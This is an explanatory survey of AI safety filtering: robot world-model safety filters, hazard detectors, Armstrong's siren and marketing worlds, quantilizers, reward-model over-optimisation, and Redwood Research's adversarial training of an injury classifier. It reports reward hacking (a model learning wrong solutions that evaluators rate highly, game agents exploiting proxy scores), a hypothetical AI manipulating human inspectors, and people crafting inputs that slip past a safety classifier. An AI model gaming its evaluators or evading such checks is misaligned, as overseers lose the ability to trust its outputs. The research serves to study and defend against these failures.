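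Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, caused a confident error in a world model by adding a slippery zone to a simulated car's map, where the car went 1.5 times as fast as usual. The world model and the ensemble meant to detect its mistakes had both learned from 1,500 drives without such a zone. The ensemble's networks all predicted roughly the normal movement, so their predictions differed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

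To address this, Cao and Bansal's filter measures, after each action, the distance between the latent that the world model predicted and the one computed from the new camera image. It uses recent distances to set a radius. For the next action, the filter searches all latents within that radius of the prediction and uses the lowest value of V it finds. The radius grows when recent predictions have been poor, making the filter more cautious, and shrinks as they improve.

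The radius comes from a variant called adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts it over time. Cao and Bansal aim for 20% of the distances to exceed the radius. Each distance that exceeds it lowers the allowed rate for the next step by 4 percentage points, and each distance that doesn't raises the rate by 1 point. These changes balance when one distance in five exceeds the radius, which keeps the long-run average near the target even if conditions change, without requiring exchangeability. In practice the filter also caps the radius, because latents far from the prediction may not describe any possible situation. The guarantee for the capped version does require exchangeability, which Cao and Bansal point out can fail if the calibration runs contain no backup actions. The guarantee also applies only to errors in the predicted latent, so it doesn't limit how often accidents happen.

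They tested the filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs that replayed recorded movements. When the camera images arrived late, the best competing filter saved only half as many failing throws as this one. In a simulation with a vase, the disagreement-based filter had the fewest failures under altered conditions, but it often stalled the arm because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter has the opposite weakness, because it becomes more cautious only after a prediction has gone wrong. It may therefore fail to prevent an accident the first time it predicts wrongly.

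### Hazards that the latent leaves out

Comparing predictions with new images can't reveal a hazard that the images don't show. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax rose above 72°C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with only an ordinary colour camera, but lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials that also used an infrared camera.

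The colour camera's weakness was easy to overlook because safe frames were much more common than unsafe ones. A simple classifier that read the colour images labelled 87% of frames correctly, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%. Kim and colleagues recommend instead measuring mutual information, expressed here as the share of the uncertainty about the safety label that an observation removes. They estimated it at 22% for the colour images and 80% for the infrared ones.

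In another of their experiments, the robot tipped an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. Colour images show a spill once it has happened, but they don't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only colour images predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

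Kim and colleagues found that a robot using only a colour camera could become safer if its world model had been trained on data from both kinds of sensor. This can help only if the colour images show some sign of the hazard, such as melting wax. For the rice, they used conformal calibration to make the filter more cautious. Both methods made the robot refuse more often.

The encoder, the network that turns observations into latents, can also lose information that is present in the images. In the experiment by Mootz and colleagues, a planner steered a ball through a simulated U-shaped maze, with a block at a random place in each run. The system received two camera images and the ball's position and speed. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had learned to make the next latent predictable, which does not require keeping information about the block.

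An action counted as a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during five pushes or while braking afterwards. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked. Mootz and colleagues compared three latents, using the same small classifier and 2% target for each. The planner's latent came from a world model trained without safety labels. The jointly trained latent came from a world model that was also trained to predict the labels. The separate safety encoder learned from the labels alone, and its latent had 20 numbers instead of 192.

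| Latent used by the filter | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Jointly trained latent | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the overall target to within sampling error. But compared with the filter that had its own encoder, the filter on the planner's latent accepted more than five times as many of the hazards caused by the block and refused almost twice as many safe actions. It still met the target because walls caused most of the hazards. For example, if the block causes a tenth of all hazards, a filter that accepts 15% of those and 0.5% of the rest accepts 1.95% overall. In a maze where blocks cause half the hazards, the same filter would accept 7.75% of all hazards.

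Mootz and colleagues checked that the block caused the filter's errors, using 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball and action, but the block was in a different place, which made the action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The planner's latents for the two scenes were almost identical. Its filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it was wrong about one scene in every pair. With the separate encoder, the filter was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's training raised the figure only from 0% to 10%, so training a shared latent with labels doesn't guarantee that it keeps the information the labels depend on.

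### How many refusals a latent forces

A filter must treat two situations alike if their latents are identical, but two latents in recorded data are almost never identical. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into 9 bins, which makes 900 cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe recorded actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazard.

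Suppose there are only three cells. The first contains 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second 30 safe actions and 1 hazard, and the third 20 safe actions and 9 hazards. A filter that accepts or refuses each cell as a whole must refuse the second and third cells to avoid accepting any hazard. It therefore refuses at least 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%.

The same argument proves the general case. If cell *j* contains *aⱼ* safe actions and *bⱼ* hazards, a filter that accepts no hazard must refuse every cell where *bⱼ* is at least 1. The number of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least the sum of *aⱼ* over those cells. Dividing that sum by the total number of safe actions gives the overlap.

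In the maze, the overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate encoder. These figures do not limit the filters in the table above, because those filters use the exact latent, can produce different results within a cell, and are allowed to accept a few hazards. The filter on the planner's latent therefore refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%.

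The overlap also depends on cell size. With 200 clusters instead of 100, it fell to 84–86% for the planner's latent and 37% for the separate encoder, and it would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell. So it is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution. Engineers can compute it before they build a filter, because it requires only recorded actions with safety labels.

### Actions unlike the labelled ones

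The threshold in the maze was set using hazards from random actions, but in use a planner proposes the actions. Each recorded action consisted of five pushes that could all differ, whereas the planner applied the same push at all five steps. A planner also searches for actions that lead to the goal, so it may return to the same tight corner repeatedly. The 2% guarantee doesn't cover the planner's proposals, and Mootz and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

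They ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The first two columns below cover the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from the goal, and the contact percentages cover all 150.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped before the goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
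| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. The ball still hit something in 7% of episodes, compared with 4% for the planner's latent and 1% for the jointly trained one, but those two filters stopped the ball so often that it had less chance to hit anything. The best filter depends on how bad a collision is compared with failing to reach the goal.

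*SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer sign that the source of the actions matters. The researchers trained vision-language models, which take both images and text, to judge whether a household robot had dropped or collided with something. The training runs came from people steering a simulated robot and from scripted changes that made it fail. On new runs of the same sort, one fine-tuned model scored 80.0 out of 100 on a measure that weights safe and unsafe runs equally. Its score fell to 67.1 when a trained robot controller produced the movements. The same model without fine-tuning scored 63.9 and 65.1 on the two sets, so the advantage from fine-tuning shrank from 16 points to 2.

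Even this test was easier than a filter's task. The models were given pictures of completed runs, and for unsafe runs the pictures were concentrated around the moment the hazard began. A robot deciding whether to act lacks that timing information.

### A trained hazard detector and general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models are trained on far more text and images than any robot's training data contains, so they might be able to judge predicted actions without special training. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them with a small detector called Safe-Guard. The robot's controller proposes 16 commands at a time, and its video predictor generates a rough picture of the result. Safe-Guard estimates the risk from the current camera views, the robot's state, the commands and the predicted picture. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats a little and tries again.

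Most of the labels came from recorded physical events, not from people judging images. An automatic system altered successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper let go too early, then ran the altered commands and recorded any collision or fall. It also staged dangers that depend on what an object is, such as a knife moving toward a person's hand. An AI agent reviewed ambiguous cases, and people checked the labels from the real robot. This produced about 25,000 labelled examples, far more than anyone could easily have labelled by hand, but the designers had to decide in advance what counts as a hazard. One of their rules is that a sharp object must not come within 5 cm of a model animal.

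The table gives balanced accuracy on a set of 300 questions, on a larger set of new examples, and on four tasks that did not appear in training. Shan and colleagues did not run the general-purpose models on the last two.

| Detector | 300 questions | New examples | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 94.2% | 92.1% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 89.4% | 73.7% |
| Small trained network without images | 78.7% | 74.4% | 60.6% |
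| GPT-6.1-Sol | 73.0% | – | – |
| GPT-6-Astra | 72.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | – | – |

The general-purpose models often missed collisions when the commands gave target joint angles for two arms. On questions about a knife and a hand, their answers depended on the presence of the knife but too little on where the hand was. Safe-Guard detected 22 of the 26 hazards that at least eight of the ten models missed.

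The comparison is not quite even, because the general-purpose models were given no predicted images, examples or list of what counted as a hazard. With fuller information and one example of each kind, the best of them reached 81.0%. Training on the labels seems to explain most of the remaining gap. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general vision-language model, and after fine-tuning it came within about three points of Safe-Guard. A small trained network given the robot's state and commands but no images also did better than every general-purpose model given no examples.

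On unseen tasks, though, Safe-Guard's score fell about 16 points, to 75.9%. That is close to what the best general-purpose models scored on the 300 questions, but the two figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether Safe-Guard or those models would do better on a new task. That comparison matters most for futures unlike the labelled ones.

Predicting the outcome did help. In a separate test, pictures of what the proposed commands would do added 4.8 points compared with using the current view alone. The gain was larger for falls and slips (7.9 points) than for collisions (2.6), because an arm's commanded position alone is often enough to detect a collision. The same difference appeared in 400 simulated trials with a handwritten collision check that had the exact shape of every object. The check cut the number of trials with collisions from 52 to 11, but it cut the number in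 which something fell only from 56 to 49, while Safe-Guard cut that number to 25.

In those trials, which used familiar tasks in new scenes, Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with any hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%. In a smaller set of trials, refusing the same share of actions at random barely helped, so more frequent refusal alone would not explain the reduction. On unseen tasks, the share of trials with any hazard fell from 29.8% to 17.3%. Shan and colleagues also gave Safe-Guard 258 more examples that people had checked, then tested it on a real robot arm with staged hazards. Hazards occurred in 43 of 60 runs without Safe-Guard and in 6 of 60 with it. In 60 runs without obstacles, it raised 3 false alarms.

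## Searching many possible worlds for one that passes inspection

A robot's filter judges one proposed action at a time, and the robot's controller offers only a few alternatives. A much more capable system could compare an enormous number of complete futures and return the one with the highest score. In 2014 Armstrong argued that such a search is dangerous even when careful people judge the results, because it finds the future that best passes their inspection.

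### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong's argument begins with a confined, evil superintelligent AI. It can only design future worlds and submit each one, with a plan for creating it, for people to inspect and approve or reject. The plans always work and the AI can't misdescribe anything, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

Inspectors judge a world by their values, the places they look, the statistics they rely on and any tricks they have for finding out what is really going on. Together these criteria act as a classifier that is far simpler than a whole world, so the AI can put a great deal of suffering where the inspection won't find it. Armstrong calls the result a siren world, which looks irresistible and hides something terrible. It might seem strange at first, but closer study could give inspectors what feel like insights into their own values and turn each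 doubt into another reason to approve. A longer inspection could then make them more likely to accept a bad world.

The AI is in the story only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through all possible worlds will come across them even if nobody designed them. Genuinely good worlds may well outnumber them, since a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it. But Armstrong also warns of what he calls marketing worlds, which need not hide any evil. Every part of a marketing world serves to impress the inspector, and the world may be terrible in all other respects.

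Suppose two superintelligences each run a world and compete for the highest score from an outside observer who inspects both. The first world has happy people who do as they like. The second has puppets that look exactly like people, and its superintelligence can make them show any feeling at any moment. The second world will probably score higher, because happy people don't spend all their time showing that they are happy.

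This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Adding more checks doesn't remove the problem. If designers filter worlds with a summary score, then an automatic test and finally human inspection, the search will return a world selected for passing all three.

### How many worlds to search

Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. The system could pick at random from all the worlds that people would find acceptable, or rank only a limited random sample. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world the search finds, which Armstrong thought better than ranking a sample.

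The system could also consider only realistic futures. Twenty-five yes/no decisions, such as which charities to support or which stocks to buy, lead to 2^25 futures, or about 33.6 million. Armstrong thinks a set this small is unlikely to contain a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI that is itself trying to pass the inspection. The set is also much more likely to contain an acceptable world than 33.6 million random worlds would be, because the decisions affect how things turn out.

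To show how the size of a search matters, Armstrong supposed that one random world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. The system draws a sample of worlds and keeps the highest-ranked one. If the sample contains a siren or marketing world, one always ranks first.

| Worlds searched | Chance of at least one acceptable world | Chance of at least one siren or marketing world |
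|---|---|---|
| 10^98 | 1% | 10^−22 |
| 10^100 | 63% | 10^−20 |
| 10^102 | almost 100% | 10^−18 |
| 10^118 | almost 100% | 1% |
| 10^120 | almost 100% | 63% |

Armstrong suggested searching 10^101 or 10^102 worlds. This number has a lot of room for error only because the invented rates differ by a factor of 10^20. If the two kinds of world were equally common, any search large enough to find one kind would also be large enough to find the other.

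A commenter objected that a larger search doesn't change the proportion of siren worlds to acceptable ones. Armstrong replied that the system picks the top-ranked world in its sample, so the result depends on whether the sample contains any siren worlds. The commenter is right if the system stops at the first world that passes, since the chance that this is a siren or marketing world is about 10^−20, however many worlds the system was prepared to search. But if it ranks all the worlds it draws, that chance grows with the number of draws, as Armstrong's reply implies.

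The commenter accepted this but still saw no reason why the top-ranked world should be worse than the others that pass. If the score has nothing to do with how good a world really is among those that pass, the top-ranked world is, on average, as good as one of them picked at random. Someone else in the discussion gave a reason to expect it to be worse. The better a world is, the harder it becomes to improve, while exploiting an inspector's biases stays about as easy. Past some point, the easiest way to raise the score may be to make the world look better at the expense of how good it really is.

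The commenter also suspected a hidden assumption in the comparison. If picking "at random" favours plausible worlds, the pick will tend to be decent because people with ordinary human values help decide what happens. The benefit then comes from those people rather than the weaker search.

### Settling for an acceptable world

Choosing a random world that passes inspection, or the first one found, avoids favoring the highest-ranked worlds. It doesn't prevent ordinary false acceptances, which can be far more common than siren worlds.

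Suppose that one world in a million is acceptable, and that the classifier accepts 99% of good worlds and 0.1% of bad ones. Among a billion random worlds, 1,000 are good, and the classifier accepts 990 of these along with about a million bad ones. Only about 0.1% of the accepted worlds are good, so a system that picks any accepted world almost always gets a bad one.

In general, if a share *g* of all worlds is good, and the classifier accepts a share *t* of the good worlds and a share *f* of the bad ones, then the share of accepted worlds that are good is *gt*/(*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*). In the table, *t* is always 99%.

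| Good worlds among all candidates | Bad worlds accepted | Good worlds among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

Settling for an "acceptable" world is safe only if, among the candidates, bad worlds that the classifier accepts are much rarer than good worlds. Armstrong's argument compares acceptable worlds with siren and marketing worlds, which are rare because they have to meet very specific criteria. A bad world can also pass without being optimised to do so, because the inspectors overlooked something.

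An inspector may wrongly accept fewer than 0.1% of bad worlds if the worlds are drawn completely at random, because most arrangements of matter contain no living people and are easy to reject. A narrow boundary of the kind in the burrito problem would lower the rate further, but it would also reject more good worlds. If errors are independent, only one in a million bad worlds would pass two inspections that each accept 0.1% of them, but the second inspection doesn't help if both accept the same bad worlds.

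Restricting the search to realistic futures helps mainly by raising the share of futures that are acceptable (the first column). If only one in a million of the futures that follow from the 25 decisions were acceptable, the set would contain about 34 good futures, and the classifier would also accept more than 33,000 bad ones. If one in ten were acceptable, 99% of the accepted futures would be good.

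When a system stops at the first acceptable option, the result also depends on the order in which it searches. Taylor and colleagues imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which easily meets that standard.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits a search with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the order in which the search considers plans. It starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as plans weighted by how likely a person would be to follow them. It ranks the plans by score and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative weights.

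The quantilizer chooses a plan *a* with a probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, where *D*(*a*) is the plan's probability under the trusted distribution. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, as in Taylor's bound for burritos. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, gives factors of 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. If a person's plans lead to disaster one time in a million, choosing from the top 1% leads to disaster at most one time in 10,000, even if every disastrous plan has a high score. In that case, a system that maximised the score might choose a disastrous plan every time.

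Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm low in this sense. MIRI adds that quantilizing avoids one weakness of settling for "good enough", which is that a system that only has to reach some standard might do so by building a second system that maximises. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose that plan if it is very rare in the trusted distribution.

The bound is useful only if good plans are fairly common in the trusted distribution. If one plan in a million is good enough, *q* has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows up to a million times the expected harm of a plan drawn from that distribution. With Armstrong's rate of one in 10^100, the factor is 10^100. According to Taylor and colleagues, the main problem with quantilizers is that it is hard to define a distribution that is safe to draw from and whose top 1% will usually solve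 the task. It is also not obvious how to choose *q*. If it is too large, mediocre plans get in, but reducing it too far may leave only plans that exploit mistakes in the score. If the only way to score well is to do harm, no value of *q* works.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. A system that chooses from the top 10% ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of choices up to 10^10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It assumes a kind of independence among the costs and shows that computing the resulting policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

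*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much good the trusted plans do that the score leaves out. Suppose half of a person's plans bring an unscored benefit of 10 and the other half an unscored harm of 10, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores higher, choosing from the top half gives a harm of 10 every time. Carey proves that without such a limit, copying the person is the only strategy with any guarantee.

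Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the score given to the agent differed from the real aim. In one, a two-dimensional hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, the maximising agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat the maximising agent in all three games. But only one quantilizer, trained on the top 1% of the hopping robot demonstrations, did substantially better than imitation of all the demonstrations. In the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

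### How much a safe score would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, express Armstrong's worry mathematically. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score will rearrange the world to suit that score, which is likely to be catastrophic. In their model, an outcome is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the outcomes of these two robots.

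They then ask how much information about people's real preferences a score must contain for a capable agent that maximises it to stay above the threshold. Their lower bound, in bits, is

(1/*p*) × *D*_KL(*V*† ‖ *v*)

Here *V*† is the safety threshold, and *v* is a value slightly above what the agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary score. *D*_KL is the divergence between two yes/no variables with these probabilities, and *p* is the chance of achieving the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. For a threshold of 0.5 and a *v* of 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the score needs at least 4 billion bits, and a yes/no label supplies at most one bit. The formula divides by *p* because most outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the score has to get a very long list of alternatives right.

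This result assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. That is close to the assumption behind the "no free lunch" theorems, and it rules out the generalisation that a learned classifier is meant to provide. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters whose members all have the same value. They argue that the bound may stay about as large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the clusters' values are still independent of each other, so a learner with a good inductive bias could need far fewer labels than the bound suggests.

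They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information above zero, optimising some score to some limited degree does better than an uninformed agent. This supports Armstrong's advice to search less hard, although the theorem doesn't specify how much optimisation is right.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Researchers can measure the effect with reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then generated *n* answers to a prompt, kept the one that the proxy scored highest and checked its gold score. As *n* grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

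They measured selection pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the distance between the distribution of selected answers and the original one. For the best of *n* answers it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as its square root, the average gain in the gold score was close to

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best choice were 32 answers, for example, selecting from 60,000 would be no better than taking one at random.

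Larger proxy models and more labels raised the gold score and delayed its later fall, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. The gold score rose and fell in a similar way under reinforcement learning against the proxy.

These curves bear on the commenters' disagreement about top-ranked worlds. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy then has a true score 2 points above average, on average, and one that scores 8 points above has a true score 4 points above. Harder selection improves the true score by less than the proxy score, but doesn't lower it on average. If the two scores were unrelated among the highest scorers, the gold score would level off. Since it fell, the very highest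 scorers must have been worse than those just below them.

Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because strong selection pushes answers outside the range of the training examples. If longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. An overlong answer that still scores well resembles a marketing world. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, the way the evil AI in Armstrong's story manipulates its inspectors. They warned against extrapolating the curves to more capable systems, which might do so.

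*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the fall can happen with only three possible answers. The system gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common answers in the right order but gives its highest score to the rare one, which is the least acceptable. The table shows the effect of drawing *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

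| Answers drawn | Chance of choosing the worst answer | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Four draws are best. With 20 the result is already slightly worse than with no selection, although the proxy score has gone on rising.

A limited search protects the user here because the overrated answer is rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies whose largest errors are the same size. With the proxy that overrates rare, poor outputs, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as optimisation increases, then drops to 0.40. The other proxy makes its largest error on an output that is already common, so the true reward falls from the start, and neither a small search nor a quantilizer helps much.

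### Labels and selection pressure

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their model the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With *M* labelled comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain is at most

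σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons mention at most 2*M* answers, and nothing is known about the rest. So at best the system picks the best of the relevant answers among those 2*M*, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the labels by only 37%.

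They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, selecting from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward each proxy could reach grew roughly as the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, barely more than the 99.0% explained by a plain logarithm, but for the larger proxies it fitted significantly better. The pattern also held when noise had changed about a third of the labels.

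Under the model, *K* should grow roughly in line with log(*pM*). For best-of-*n* selection, this means the number of answers drawn should be roughly proportional to the number of comparisons. Finding the exact peak is harder, because Aouad and colleagues located it by checking gold scores, which nobody has for an unprecedented future.

### Ensembles as a partial remedy

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why small errors in a reward can have large effects. Standard training maximises the reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is the answer's reward. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, that answer becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to the others when λ is 1, and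 about 22,000 times too likely when λ is 0.1.

Averaging several reward models can reduce such errors, but not errors that all the models share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are unbiased, training on the average approaches the result of training on the true reward as the number of models grows. If ten models make independent errors of about 1 point, the error in their average is about 0.32 points, and with λ at 0.1 the factor of 22,000 drops to about 24.

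*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts earlier findings that ensembles of reward models work better when their members were pretrained separately than when they all started from one pretrained model, but that even separately pretrained members all share some failures. It also describes an experiment in which disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to the actual errors, so people can't rely on disagreement to choose which answers to check.

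In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems from evaluations of its solutions, without being given the correct answers. The reward was smoother with several models as evaluators than when the model was its only evaluator. But as with a single evaluator, accuracy improved at first and then fell with further training, while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. The model had apparently found ways to write wrong solutions that all the evaluators rated highly.

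## A classifier of injuries in stories, and inputs built to fool it

A search for high scores can turn up a classifier's mistakes by accident, and people can also look for them on purpose. An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In adversarial training, people or programs construct such inputs, label them correctly and add them to the training data to try to make the next version of the classifier harder to fool.

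Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a project that Christiano had proposed. They wanted a filter for a story-writing model that would almost never let through a sentence in which someone gets hurt. These sentences, though harmless in themselves, stood in for outcomes so bad that a system must not cause even one. People might check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but they could not check hundreds of millions in use, so the classifier would have to be reliable on its own.

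### What counted as an injury

A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the probability that the fourth sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and the first model wrote another, up to 100 times.

Labellers followed a written rule that a sentence was injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than the story had suggested. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted too. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog post about the project, describes an eight-page document of edge cases, under which hurting a vampire counted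 as an injury but hurting a zombie or an AI did not. Labellers could also answer "unsure", which was treated as an injury in training to make the classifier more conservative.

The first classifier learned from fan fiction alone. Three rounds of adversarial training then added the other examples in the table.

| Source | Training examples | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 166,210 | 10% |
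| Written by people to fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases of those | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten by people using an editing tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Each time Ziegler and colleagues added adversarial examples, they removed the same number of ordinary ones, so all four classifiers learned from 166,210 examples. Any improvement would therefore come from the kind of examples rather than their number.

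They made the threshold as strict as they could while keeping filtered sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones, as judged by contractors who compared the two. The thresholds were close to 0.2%, so the filter rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 1 in 500 chance of containing an injury. If those probabilities were accurate, this threshold would be right for someone who thought a false acceptance was about 500 times as bad as a false rejection.

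The filter refused about a quarter of harmless sentences, but contractors still preferred its choices about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. These refusals matter little here because the story-writing model can write another sentence, but they would matter more in a task with only a few good answers.

### Failures in ordinary stories and constructed ones

Ziegler and colleagues tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first and last classifiers each missed two of the injuries. The researchers also estimated that the whole filter would let an injury through in 3.0 of every 100,000 accepted sentences before adversarial training and 2.2 after it, but with so few failures the difference could easily be due to chance.

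Contractors then tried to make the classifier fail, with and without a tool that suggested wording changes. The table gives the average time they took to find a failure.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the time, which is an improvement, but half an hour of work is still a weak defence. For comparison, someone reading randomly chosen accepted sentences at ten seconds each would need about 93 hours to find one failure of the first classifier.

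Most of the constructed failures that got past the last classifier also got past the earlier ones, so adversarial training had evidently left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones. The failures became milder, with more hints of injury and fewer direct descriptions. Many were debatable, and labellers disagreed about 10% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. But the failures were milder partly because of who was looking for them. After about an hour with the same tool, one of the researchers got the classifier to accept a passage in which a character unmistakably dies.

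Redwood Research wanted a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published a few months after its first public report on the project, it conceded that the work had fallen well short of this aim and that the first report's tone had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random stories or eliminated blatant failures. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples and becoming more likely to flag anything written that way.

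The classifier had barely learned to recognize injuries in the examples from the editing tool. With a threshold of 50% instead of 0.2%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out examples from the tool as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. It caught some of them in practice only because the 0.2% threshold was so strict.

Redwood Research thought that better choices might have given better results, so it did not treat the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work. It had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged borderline cases. Rewarding them for blatant injuries would have produced more useful training data. The team had also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the editing tool, so contractors could repeat tricks that worked. Frequent retraining would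 have forced them to find new ones.

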